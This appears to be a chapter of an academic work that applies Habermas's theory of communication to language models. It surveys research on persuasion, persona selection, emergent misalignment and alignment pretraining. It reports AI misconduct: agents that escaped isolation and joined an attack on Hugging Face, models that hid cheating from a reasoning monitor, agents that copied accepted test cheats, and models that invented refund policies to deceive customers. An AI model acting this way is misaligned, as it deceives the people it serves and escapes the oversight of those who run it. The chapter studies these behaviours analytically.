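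Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on large studies of this kind, recalls the ideal that people should yield only to what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". She points out that this requires reliable information about many positions. In Habermas's terms, the persuaders in these experiments acted strategically, because the researchers had fixed the conclusion in advance. Yet they did so by making claims that a hearer could challenge, which he associates with communicative action.

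### Moral verdicts under questioning

A persuasive model might still fail to defend its reasons when someone questions them. To test this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer and scored how well each model defended its verdict, whatever the verdict was.

The researchers examined both the reasoning the tested model produced before its verdict and the justification it gave the reader. Another model, acting as judge, identified the pattern of argument in each text, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. Each pattern comes with standard questions, which the judge adapted to the case. If the tested model had argued from consequences, the judge might ask how likely those consequences were. The tested model answered, and two judge models scored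 whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

The models' answers nearly always addressed the questions. Their defences failed at least one criterion in 18.2 per cent of the scored cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8 per cent of its cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6 per cent, and together they produced about two-thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed in 1 per cent, but the researchers could score only its justifications because its developer encrypts its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also the two judges, and both failed Claude's defences about equally often on the criterion where Claude did worst.

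Weak defences contained more words like "might" and "could" and more expressions of doubt. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1 per cent of cases. More often they qualified a claim after a question challenged it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that this may be right. Someone who qualifies a claim in front of a person it affects may be moving towards agreement, as Habermas would want, but nobody in these dilemmas was there to accept or reject the concession.

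For every model the researchers could compare, the justification also used a different pattern of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the single judge that sorted the texts. But the shift towards consequences suggests that models sometimes give readers different reasons from those in their earlier reasoning, perhaps because consequences are easier to defend in a short answer.

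The judges' agreement with each other bears on Habermas's stronger claim. They agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6 per cent of cases, whereas two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Models can therefore assess reasons fairly consistently, as well as produce them. Neither ability shows that a reason can persuade a model, let alone change its final goals. A good fraudster would also pass a test that rewards defending whatever conclusion one has reached. Henselmans and colleagues note that the same models failed separate tests of whether their moral verdicts as agents were coherent, so a model that can defend a verdict may not follow it when it acts.

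## Whether a model trained on text shares the background of human speech

Anyone who defends a statement with reasons leaves nearly everything else unquestioned. Levine's *Lifeworld and System* explains Habermas's example of this, a request on a building site. An older worker sends a younger newcomer to fetch beer and tells him to be back in a few minutes. The older worker assumes that the crew drinks beer during breaks, that somebody nearby sells it, and that the newest man runs errands. The younger man can dispute one of these assumptions, for example by answering, "But I don't have a car." He could not dispute all of them at once and still make sense of the request.

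### The lifeworld from Husserl to Habermas

The philosopher Edmund Husserl used the word "lifeworld" for the world of everyday experience and practice. He thought scientists depend on this world but lose sight of it when they describe nature through measurements and mathematics. Alfred Schutz applied the idea to social life, describing how people trust that the world will go on much as they have known it and that what worked before will work again.

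Husserl started from an individual mind, whereas Habermas starts from people talking to each other. In Habermas's account, the lifeworld has three parts, and communicative action renews all of them.

| Part | What it contains | On the building site | How talk renews it | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Knowledge that people use to interpret situations | Beer belongs to the break | People pass on knowledge and revise it | Words, books and tools, as well as actions |
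| Society | Legitimate ties and rules within groups | The newest man runs errands | People coordinate their actions and strengthen their ties | Institutions, laws and customs |
| Personality | Motives and abilities that let someone speak and act | The younger man can take a brusque request without offence | People form and keep their identities | Human bodies |

The younger man helps to keep the custom alive if he fetches the beer, but the custom changes if he objects that he came to lay bricks and the others agree with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas also uses "lifeworld" for particular areas of life, such as the family, where people mostly coordinate by talking. The question about language models concerns the lifeworld as shared background.

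Habermas needs this background, the lifeworld, to explain how communicative action can hold a society together. A hearer can reject any remark, so talk might be as likely to start quarrels as to settle them if the lifeworld didn't keep most objections from arising.

Nobody can put the background completely into words. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Habermas compares it to the ground, which people assume is unshakable without noticing the assumption until there is an earthquake. Even then, they make explicit only a small part of what they know. He criticizes Schutz for overlooking that this limit also applies to theorists, who cannot bring the whole lifeworld into view just by deciding to study it.

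People who share a lifeworld can still deceive each other. Habermas says that strategic actors also have a lifeworld background, but treat the people in it as objects to influence. Viktor can lie to tourists about the ice partly because he knows what they take for granted. So even if a language model had the whole human background, it might still use it to deceive people, as Viktor does.

### Monti's linguistic machines

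Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, argues that language models lack the background behind all three validity claims. A speaker who claims that something is true has some contact with the natural world, but a model's claims derive from those in its training text. A speaker who claims to be in the right relies on relationships with others who share a lifeworld, which a model doesn't have. People show sincerity by acting consistently with what they say, but models have no "actions" to display "beyond their writing". Monti concludes that models' communicative competence, the practical knowledge of how to address claims to others, is only "structurally derivative".

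Monti also denies that models are communicative agents. Such agents can change what they do because of the reasons they exchange with others, and they can question the rules they follow. A model may correct a mistake when a user points it out, but its developers set its guidelines and often keep them secret. If they ban a word, Monti says, the model can't use it or contest the ban.

Monti compares such speakers to animals, drawing on what Habermas wrote about them. People who live with animals interact with them and have duties towards them, although the animals cannot answer for anything. Monti thinks models can likewise contribute to human discussions, even with original ideas, as long as people answer for the contributions. Whoever brings a model's text into a debate must disclose its source and be ready to defend its claims.

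Monti revises this account in the 2026 article that also discusses domination. Borrowing Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know and what they produce, he now calls models "linguistic machines", which perform communicatively without full communicative competence or agency. He has also dropped the remark that models do nothing but write, and now says that they have no internal subjective states. In 2024 he had written only that their claims about such states do not reflect any "we know of". The earlier wording is easier to defend, since nobody has a test that rules such states out.

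### How much of the background text carries

Habermas distinguished a person's "subjective mind" from an "objective mind", the store of shared meanings that people have expressed in symbols and that shapes each new member of a culture. Monti grants that models learn from this store, which begins a reply to his own argument.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes what language models get from human text. People write to ask for things, offer things or express opinions, and their texts bear traces of these needs. A model has no direct access to the needs, but its internal representations reflect them indirectly. It also learns from far more text than any person could read. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 56,000 years to read. Sharoff's example of what can go wrong is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 told a reporter it loved him and urged him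 to leave his wife. The chatbot produced the kind of text people write when in love, without the need that leads them to write it.

If people make their shared background explicit a little at a time, whenever something goes wrong, then a large collection of text contains the results of millions of such occasions, even if writers otherwise leave out what everyone takes for granted. It includes complaints from apprentices, advice to newcomers and stories about a man who came back with lemonade. A model that predicts such stories well has probably learned much of the background that explains why the crew laughed.

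Habermas's own account suggests that this reply is strong for culture. He says that culture exists in books and documents as well as in actions, so a model can learn much of it by reading. Text also describes the ties and customs that make up society, but reading about a group does not make anyone a member of it. The reply is weakest for personality, which Habermas locates in human bodies.

A model's background is also more general than a crew's, which includes particular facts about its members. Suppose the older worker asks an AI agent on his phone to order the beer. The agent may choose a sensible amount and a shop that delivers. But its training data would not include the fact that one bricklayer gave up drinking in March, or that the others have quietly bought him apple juice since. A new colleague would not know this either, but he could find out by asking.

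### Asking instead of assuming

In research on conversation, "common ground" is the knowledge that speakers treat as shared, and "grounding" is the process of building and checking it. People do this when they ask "Which one do you mean?" or say "I see."

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models write turns in existing conversations and compared them with the turns people had written. The models asked for clarification and checked understanding less often than people did, and mostly wrote as if common ground already existed. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues examined records of people using AI assistants. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Conversations in which grounding failed early were more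 likely to break down later.

Part of this difference may come from the roles, because someone who answers requests has less occasion to make them. The models are also old, so the figures may not hold for the agents of 2026. But the 2024 study found that training on people's preferences between answers reduced the number of grounding acts. Human writing is full of people asking each other what they mean, and post-training apparently suppressed some of what the models had learned from it. Their failure to ask therefore does not show that text lacks this part of the background.

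### Monti's premises and the agents of 2026

Monti wrote mainly about chatbots. Suppose Viktor's booking agent can read an electronic gauge in the ice, keeps records of past conversations and can send messages on its own.

When this agent tells a tourist that the ice is nine centimetres thick, its statement depends on this morning's reading as well as its training text. If she doubts the figure, the agent can take another reading. Its contact with the ice is indirect, but so is Viktor's when he looks at the gauge from his office. Monti's premise about truth therefore no longer holds for agents of this kind.

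His premise about sincerity also needs revision. If the agent writes, "I'll check again at six and tell you if it's thinner", the tourist can compare those words with the record of what it did. Monti proposed this test in 2024. It works for announced intentions but not for feelings.

Research on introspection also bears on sincerity. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reviews experiments in which models described tendencies that researchers had trained into them. In another experiment, a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and found that this influenced the model's reports about its own states, though highly unreliably. These results show that models' reports about themselves can depend on their internal activity, but not that models have experiences. Monti's 2026 article leaves out this dependence when it treats such reports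 as purely a product of human-like design.

Monti's premise about social relationships is more convincing. Monti means relationships between peers, who can trade places and hold each other responsible. The agent may have dealt with a regular customer for two winters and have a record of every promise and complaint, but that does not make it a peer.

His claim that models cannot question their rules is partly wrong. A chatbot can state objections to its developers' rules if a user asks, and agents can also act against their rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the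 attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These agents got around the limits that people had set instead of contesting them. Contesting them would have meant giving reasons to the people who set them, who could then have answered. What the agents did looks more like strategic action than like the communicative agency that Monti finds missing.

### Norms that stay on the human side

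Fenoglio's account does not depend on what models can do. He calls conversation between people and models "asymmetric communication" because the people supply all of its norms. Applied to the ice, his first condition means that the tourist and Viktor decide whether the agent's statement is correct. The second means that people have to answer for it if the tourist falls through, and the third that the agent's warning has no standing as a warning if nobody reads it.

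Fenoglio bases this account partly on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication is complete only when the receiver understands something, whatever went on in the sender. This lets Fenoglio say that people really do communicate with models. He also takes from Brandom the idea that speakers undertake commitments and keep score of each other's, and he thinks models never do this. This remains true of more capable models, although it is easier to forget with them.

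He applies the same analysis to the July incident. The agents pursued an objective that people had given them, faster than anyone could supervise, and people had to detect the break-in and answer for it. This fits what happened in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI rather than the agents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

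The condition about correctness is harder to accept. Suppose Viktor types that the ice is 19 centimetres thick, and the agent replies that the gauge shows 9. The agent seems to have assessed his statement and found it wrong. Fenoglio can answer that the correction counts only because Viktor accepts it. But Viktor can also ignore a human colleague who corrects him. The difference is that she can complain to others, who would recognize her right to do so.

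Fenoglio says that his criterion concerns a speaker's position, not its behaviour. To make a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its right to be believed. No test of a model could show that it has such a position. Better models would therefore not make the account obsolete, but the account is also limited because it describes how people treat models more than what models lack. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

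### Whether a model can assert anything

The dispute about whether models make assertions depends on the same choice between what goes on in a speaker and how others treat the speaker. According to Gvoždiak's survey of research on models and meaning, some philosophers deny that models perform any speech acts, while others allow that they may make assertions. Assertion is a plausible exception because it seems to demand less than acts such as promising, which commits the speaker to future conduct, or ordering, which usually requires authority.

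The case against AI assertion rests on the idea that speaking is a kind of action. People speak to inform, amuse or threaten, and if a model has no intentions of its own, it does none of these things. On this view, the agent's message about the ice is like the reading on the gauge. The case in favour rests on the commitments a speaker takes on. If asserting something means becoming liable to challenge and correction, a system might assert things without any inner experience.

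Hila (2026), in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem*, takes a position in between, describing models as "asymmetrical communicative agents" that meet the behavioural conditions for communicative action but not the intentional ones. On this account, models cannot yet perform genuine illocutionary acts, but they can advance validity claims and have considerable perlocutionary effects. They also belong to a "digital lifeworld", and people can easily use them for strategic ends.

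This position is hard to combine with Habermas's theory. He held that a speaker can produce a perlocutionary effect only by first getting across an illocutionary act, such as a warning. If the agent's message keeps the tourist off the ice, it does so because she takes it as a warning. Either the agent has warned her, or her taking it that way is enough for the effect. The second seems right in many cases, and it suggests that a model's words can affect hearers because hearers bring to them the expectations they have of people. The effect would then depend, in a way, on communicative speech, even if the model never performs a speech act.

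Monti's proposal that people stand in for models avoids the problem for now. If Viktor adopts the agent's messages as his own, he makes the assertion and the tourist knows whom to accuse. But he may not have read the message or know why the agent sent it. In that case he can compensate her but cannot give her the reasons she asks for. Monti accepts that responsibility does not simply pass from a model to one person, and divides it among owners, developers, users and those who share the text. Dividing it among more people makes it harder to find anyone who can defend the claim.

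An institution could make the agent itself answerable in some respects. A company can answer for a promise even though nobody thinks it has experiences. The lake's authorities could require every booking agent to hold a deposit and a licence, take part of the deposit for each false report, and revoke the licence after three. Tourists could then challenge the agent's statements, and the authorities could punish it for false ones, so it would meet much of Fenoglio's criterion.

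The criterion also requires that the agent bear the consequences, which depends on whether losing the licence matters to it. It would matter to an agent whose goal is to fill the huts, because it could no longer take bookings. But this agent would be answerable only in the way Viktor is. It would have a reason to avoid false reports only when somebody might discover them, so it would have no reason to be truthful with a tourist who could never find out.

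## Growing up among speakers compared with training on text

In Habermas's account of moral development, children first obey rules to stay out of trouble, and later come to regard some rules as binding through their dealings with other people. A booking agent that avoids false reports only to keep its licence is roughly at the level of a small child. A language model doesn't interact with other people in this way while it learns to predict text.

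### From obedience to argument

In his 1974 lecture *Moral Development and Ego Identity*, Habermas drew on two American thinkers. The philosopher George Herbert Mead had argued that people acquire a self by learning to see their own conduct as others see it. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had sorted the reasons people give for moral judgments into six stages. Habermas tried to derive Kohlberg's stages from what a child can grasp at each of three levels of interaction.

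Suppose a girl called Lena plays ice hockey. At five, she understands that other people want things and that her actions can get her rewarded or punished. Adults can see what she intends, but they can't yet hold her responsible for neglecting a role, because she doesn't know what a role is.

By the age of ten, a girl might be the goalkeeper on a hockey team. A defender chases the puck because he expects her to guard the goal, and she knows that he expects this. She can now see guarding the goal as something she owes the team, even when she would rather chase the puck herself. If she wanders off, the others can demand an explanation, and "I felt like it" won't satisfy them. Her identity now rests partly on other people recognizing her as a goalkeeper, a daughter and a pupil.

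At fifteen she may ask why the youngest players always have to carry the goals home. She is then judging the rule itself and has to argue about it. Her team, family and school also want incompatible things from her, so she needs an identity that doesn't depend on any one role. Habermas thought this identity lay in the ability to remain a consistent and credible person across all her roles, and that people usually don't fully achieve it.

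Kohlberg's stages describe how her reasons change. Suppose she skated past the warning flags and admits it to her father.

| Stage | Lena's reason for telling the truth |
|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | He will take her skates away if he catches her lying |
| 2. Exchange | If she owns up, he will let her skate tomorrow |
| 3. Approval | A good daughter doesn't lie to her father |
| 4. Law and order | The skating club's rules require it |
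| 5. Social contract | The members examined the rule and agreed on it |
| 6. Universal principle | Her conscience tells her that nobody should deceive others about a danger |

Viktor, who is honest with customers who will come back, is at the second stage. Habermas added a seventh stage because at the sixth a person still tests a norm alone. At the seventh, everyone concerned tests it together and discusses what each of them really needs. He offered the derivation as a conjecture and warned that people who judge at a high stage may act at a lower one under the stress of a conflict.

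James Johnson argued from Habermas's own work on development that the capacity for strategic action emerges at the same stage as norm-governed interaction and is a precondition of it. The reason may be that both depend on working out what other people expect. A child keeping goal in hockey needs this ability to guard the goal as her defender expects, and she can use it to fool a striker by leaning the wrong way. She also couldn't understand staying in goal as a duty without seeing what she might gain by leaving it. If Johnson is right, children don't first learn to follow norms and only later learn to exploit them, so this stage of childhood doesn't support the historical version of the parasitism thesis. It doesn't show that strategy comes first either, since infants point to help other people years earlier.

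### Learning by prediction

Nobody holds a language model responsible for anything during pretraining. The training procedure compares the model's predictions with existing text and calculates a measure of error, the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

The sum runs over all T tokens in the text, where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

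Suppose a text begins "Mara drilled a hole and found that the ice was", and the model gives "thick" a probability of 0.6, "thin" 0.3 and "melting" 0.1. The actual next word is "thin", so the loss on that word is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Training calculates how each of the model's internal numbers affected the loss and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. If this raises "thin" to 0.44 and lowers "thick" to 0.46, the loss falls to 0.82.

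In one story, Anna finds that the ice is three centimetres thick and, worried about a tourist, tells her it is "thin". In another, Viktor finds the same thickness but tells the tourist it is "thick" because he wants to rent out a hut. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, whether that word is the honest report or the lie. If the model treated Viktor as honest and gave "thick" a probability of only 0.1, its loss on that word would be 2.30, and training would make it less likely to treat him as honest. When a story gives no hint of the owner's motives, and 30 in 100 such owners lie, the average loss is lowest if the model gives the lie a probability of 0.3.

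To predict Viktor's lie well, a model needs some record of the real thickness, Viktor's purpose, and what the tourist will believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar example from a Claude model that had only been pretrained. In a story the model completed, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Pretraining thus teaches a model what honesty is, as we would expect from the conceptual version of the parasitism thesis, but doesn't give it a general preference for honesty.

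### Ratings, rewards and being held to account

Post-training does introduce preferences. Developers train the model on conversations between a user and an assistant. They can use the same loss as in pretraining on examples in which the assistant behaves well. They can also collect ratings and make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. For tasks with a checkable result, they let the model make many attempts and raise the probability of what it did in the attempts that scored well. An honest report now has an advantage over a lie if the rater or the automatic check can distinguish them.

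When Lena's teammates ask why she left the goal, she can answer that the defender told her to, and they may drop the complaint and blame him instead. A low rating resembles a scolding, but it changes the model even if there was a good reason for the answer or the rater was wrong. Some developers write down principles and train the model to criticize its own answers by them. This brings reasons into the process, but the training goes ahead whether or not the model would accept those reasons.

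Sanctions can also teach concealment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check models' written reasoning for cheating and included the monitor's findings in the training reward. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A child punished for lying may likewise learn to lie better, so concealment alone doesn't distinguish models from children.

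The stakes are different for a child and a model. In Habermas's account, a child comes to satisfy her needs through other people's affection and recognition, which she can lose by breaking their rules. There is no evidence that a model has a comparable need before training on ratings begins. A low rating weakens whatever disposition produced the answer, which is closer to breeding a dog for temperament than to scolding it.

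There is no reciprocity between a model and its developers. Habermas calls a relationship completely reciprocal if each person may expect of the other whatever the other may expect of them. A parent and child's relationship falls short of this, but Lena will grow up and be able to hold her father to the rules he taught her. A model's developers keep rating it however capable it becomes. Monti sees a similar imbalance when people talk to chatbots, because people can explain themselves, though often badly, while chatbots are structurally unable to. He thinks chatbots would come closer to reciprocity if they could show which training sources lay behind a statement, but that this wouldn't be enough.

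Monti also points out that children learn language from spoken conversations about things they can perceive, whereas models learn it from patterns in written text. He concludes that models have mastered the form of language far better than its use for getting things done with other people. That conclusion is hard to defend now that models out-argue expert debaters. A better version of his point is that models have acquired this skill without the relationships through which, if Habermas is right, children take on obligations as they learn it.

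### One Assistant and many voices

Lena has one body and one past, and people who catch her lying will remember it. Pretraining gives a model nothing like this. Marks and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic compare a pretrained model to an author who can write a vast range of characters, or "personas". On their account, post-training mainly selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines its traits.

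Part of the evidence is that models sometimes behave like characters that no developer would have wanted. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning so that it mentioned hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal of runaway AI systems in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, so it probably came from the text the model was trained on. Inside the models, certain patterns of network activity appear when a human character in ordinary text is secretive or sarcastic, and when researchers activate these patterns artificially, the Assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic too. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

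Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. On one view, the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. On another, it resembles a computer running a simulation, with no aims outside the characters it simulates. Whether a model can acquire norms depends heavily on which view is right. If the first is, we can learn no more about the model from the Assistant's honesty than we can learn about an actor from their lines.

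### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, and some expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversations presented the insecure code as educational.

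Marks and colleagues explain this result by asking what sort of character would give such an answer, although it at first seems to suggest that models learn norms as a connected whole, so that training a model to break one weakens the others. To illustrate their explanation with invented numbers, suppose the odds of the Assistant being careful rather than malicious start at 99 to 1. A careful character puts a security flaw in 1 answer in 100, and a malicious one does so in 1 answer in 2. After one flawed answer, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. After a second, the malicious character is about 25 times as likely as the careful one. But if the user had asked for insecure code for a lesson, both characters would have supplied it, and the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1.

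Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the comparison explains why the educational version was harmless. People reason similarly about one another. At Kohlberg's third stage, children start to care whether someone meant well, and they can then excuse an act they would otherwise hold against the person's character.

The connection between the traits need not be moral, however. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. No norm links the two, but nineteenth-century writers used the old names and lived when there were 38 states. Honesty, kindness and secure programming may likewise occur together in a model because the same kinds of people show all three. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that models learn norms in clusters, but weak evidence that they grasp any reason for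 the whole cluster. It also shows that a model can exchange one cluster for another after fairly narrow training.

### Changing what the text says about AI

If the Assistant is a character drawn from text, then what people write about AI should affect how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested this by pretraining four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in the material about AI systems in their training text. For two of them, the researchers added invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1 per cent of the text.

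The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between two actions. In one situation, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The added text included documents matching some of the questions but not others. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

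| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models learned from a great deal of ordinary human writing, including warnings, promises and apologies. Yet their choices as an AI assistant varied widely with what their training text said about AI. Knowing the norms of human discourse evidently doesn't determine whether a model applies them to the character it plays. This favours the idea that models learn roles. But within the role, good conduct carried over to situations that the added documents hadn't covered, so the models had learned more than a list of answers.

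The effect survived post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given well-behaved examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one given ordinary text. The model given badly behaved examples also behaved better after post-training than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. This pattern would be unlikely in a child who only imitated what she heard, and it casts doubt on the simple idea that models become whatever people write about them.

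Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models were far less capable than the best ones. The added documents also explained why the AI system rejected the bad option, but the experiment can't show whether the examples would have been enough without the explanations. Good examples in pretraining also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment.

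### Copying an accepted cheat

Vaid tested whether agents keep to an explicit rule when they see others break it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could see a record of one another's work. Among those who saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

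The record gave agents both a sign of approval and a method that worked. Approval clearly mattered, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated with no example to copy, after learning only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. The method mattered too. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

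Habermas thinks that a growing child learns to tell a rule that people merely follow from one that deserves to be followed. The agents often treated "accepted" as if it meant "acceptable". In two conditions, an honest teammate posted the same warning, which named the faulty test and the rule and so gave the agents equally good reasons not to cheat. When the record left the cheat unlabelled, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent did.

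Vaid cites research showing that people, too, follow rules less when they see others break them with approval. So the agents may have learned the common human norm that what the group tolerates is allowed, and applied it instead of the written rule.

The agents' cheating was more like a role than a lasting trait. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, rising from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models' weights stayed the same, so only the setting can explain these changes.

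Claude Opus 5.5 behaved the same way across settings, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. For Habermas, people show a mature identity when they stay consistent while others expect incompatible things of them, and here a model stayed consistent without growing up among speakers. Vaid suspects that differences in post-training partly explain why it didn't give in as other models did. But this result comes from one kind of task, and Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

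## How language-model agents speak when deception would pay

The agents that copied a teammate's cheat only had to get past an automatic check. In other experiments, an agent talks to someone who will act on what it says, and the agent benefits if that person comes to believe something false.

Suppose Viktor's booking agent tells a tourist that the ice is twelve centimetres thick when the gauge shows four. The agent may have misread the gauge or spoken strategically. We can ask which it was without deciding whether the agent has intentions. If it reports four centimetres when no booking depends on the answer, and twelve when one does, the booking explains the false figure. We use "lying" in this behavioural sense, to mean that a model makes a false claim that serves its goal, although it can state the truth when it doesn't have that goal.

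### Refusing a refund the company owes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies this idea in a test called KnownLieBench. The researchers first give a model a company's policy and a customer's record and ask a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. Only cases that the model answers correctly count towards its lying rate. The same model then talks with the customer, played by another model, for up to ten turns.

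In some conversations the model has a private business objective that favours refusing but doesn't mention lying. In others the researchers tell it to deny the claim and invent an explanation. The 112 cases cover eight kinds of service, from airline refunds to debt collection. In 64 cases the customer is in the right, and the researchers use the other 48 to check that the model can recognize a justified refusal. A judge model, GPT-5.1, has to quote the exact words of any false claim it reports. The table gives the results for customers who began the conversation wary.

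| Models | Lied with a business incentive only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 | 0–2% | 0–36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3–9% | 83–88% |
| Grok 4.3, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi-K2.5 | 26–40% | 86–97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44–53% | 86–98% |

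Under the same incentive, some models never lied and others lied in about half the cases. All of them were trained on human writing, so such training evidently doesn't determine how a model speaks when honesty costs its employer money. The two columns also measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 88 per cent of cases when told to but in only 9 per cent when it merely had a reason to, so it was able to lie but usually didn't unless told to.

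Outside debt collection, between 82 and 96 per cent of the lies involved a false policy, such as an invented rule about opened packages. The agents gave customers the kind of reason an honest clerk would give. A customer who asked "Why not?" got an answer that sounded like something they could check, and if they did check, they could find that no such rule existed.

The researchers programmed wary customers to check more often than trusting ones. Among the eleven models that lied most, incentive-driven lies succeeded about 18 per cent of the time with wary customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones. Because the customers' behaviour was programmed, this difference is weak evidence about real people. The models lied about equally often to both groups, whereas Viktor lies only to tourists who won't find out. But the models may not have noticed how trusting a customer was, since nobody told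 them.

A model that answers the neutral question correctly could still lose track of the answer during a conversation. To check for this, the researchers decoded the internal activity of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, in sixteen simpler scenarios. Before Qwen replied, its activity distinguished customers with a valid claim from those without one. This signal weakened as Qwen began a deceptive answer. The researchers had instructed the models to deceive in this pilot, so it shows only that Qwen still had the information available under that instruction.

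### Cicero and its promises

The dispute over whether a program negotiates honestly predates these models. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their written moves at the same time, and no rule requires them to keep their promises. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once.

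Cicero's designers tied its messages to the moves it was planning, and described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. Once England felt safe, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

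Cicero's design allows such conduct because it recalculated its plans as the game went on, so it could send a message that matched its plan and drop the plan a moment later. In Habermas's terms, a promise to England is sincere if the speaker plans to keep it when making it, but it also binds the speaker not to abandon the plan just because a better one turns up. A program whose messages report its current plan can be sincere each time and still be useless as an ally. The North Sea case looks worse, because the agreement with Germany came before the assurance to England.

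### Impostors who hedge and impostors who lie

More recent studies use games in which some players must hide their roles. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who do small jobs around a spaceship, while a few impostors secretly kill them. Players meet occasionally to discuss their suspicions, then vote on whether to eject someone.

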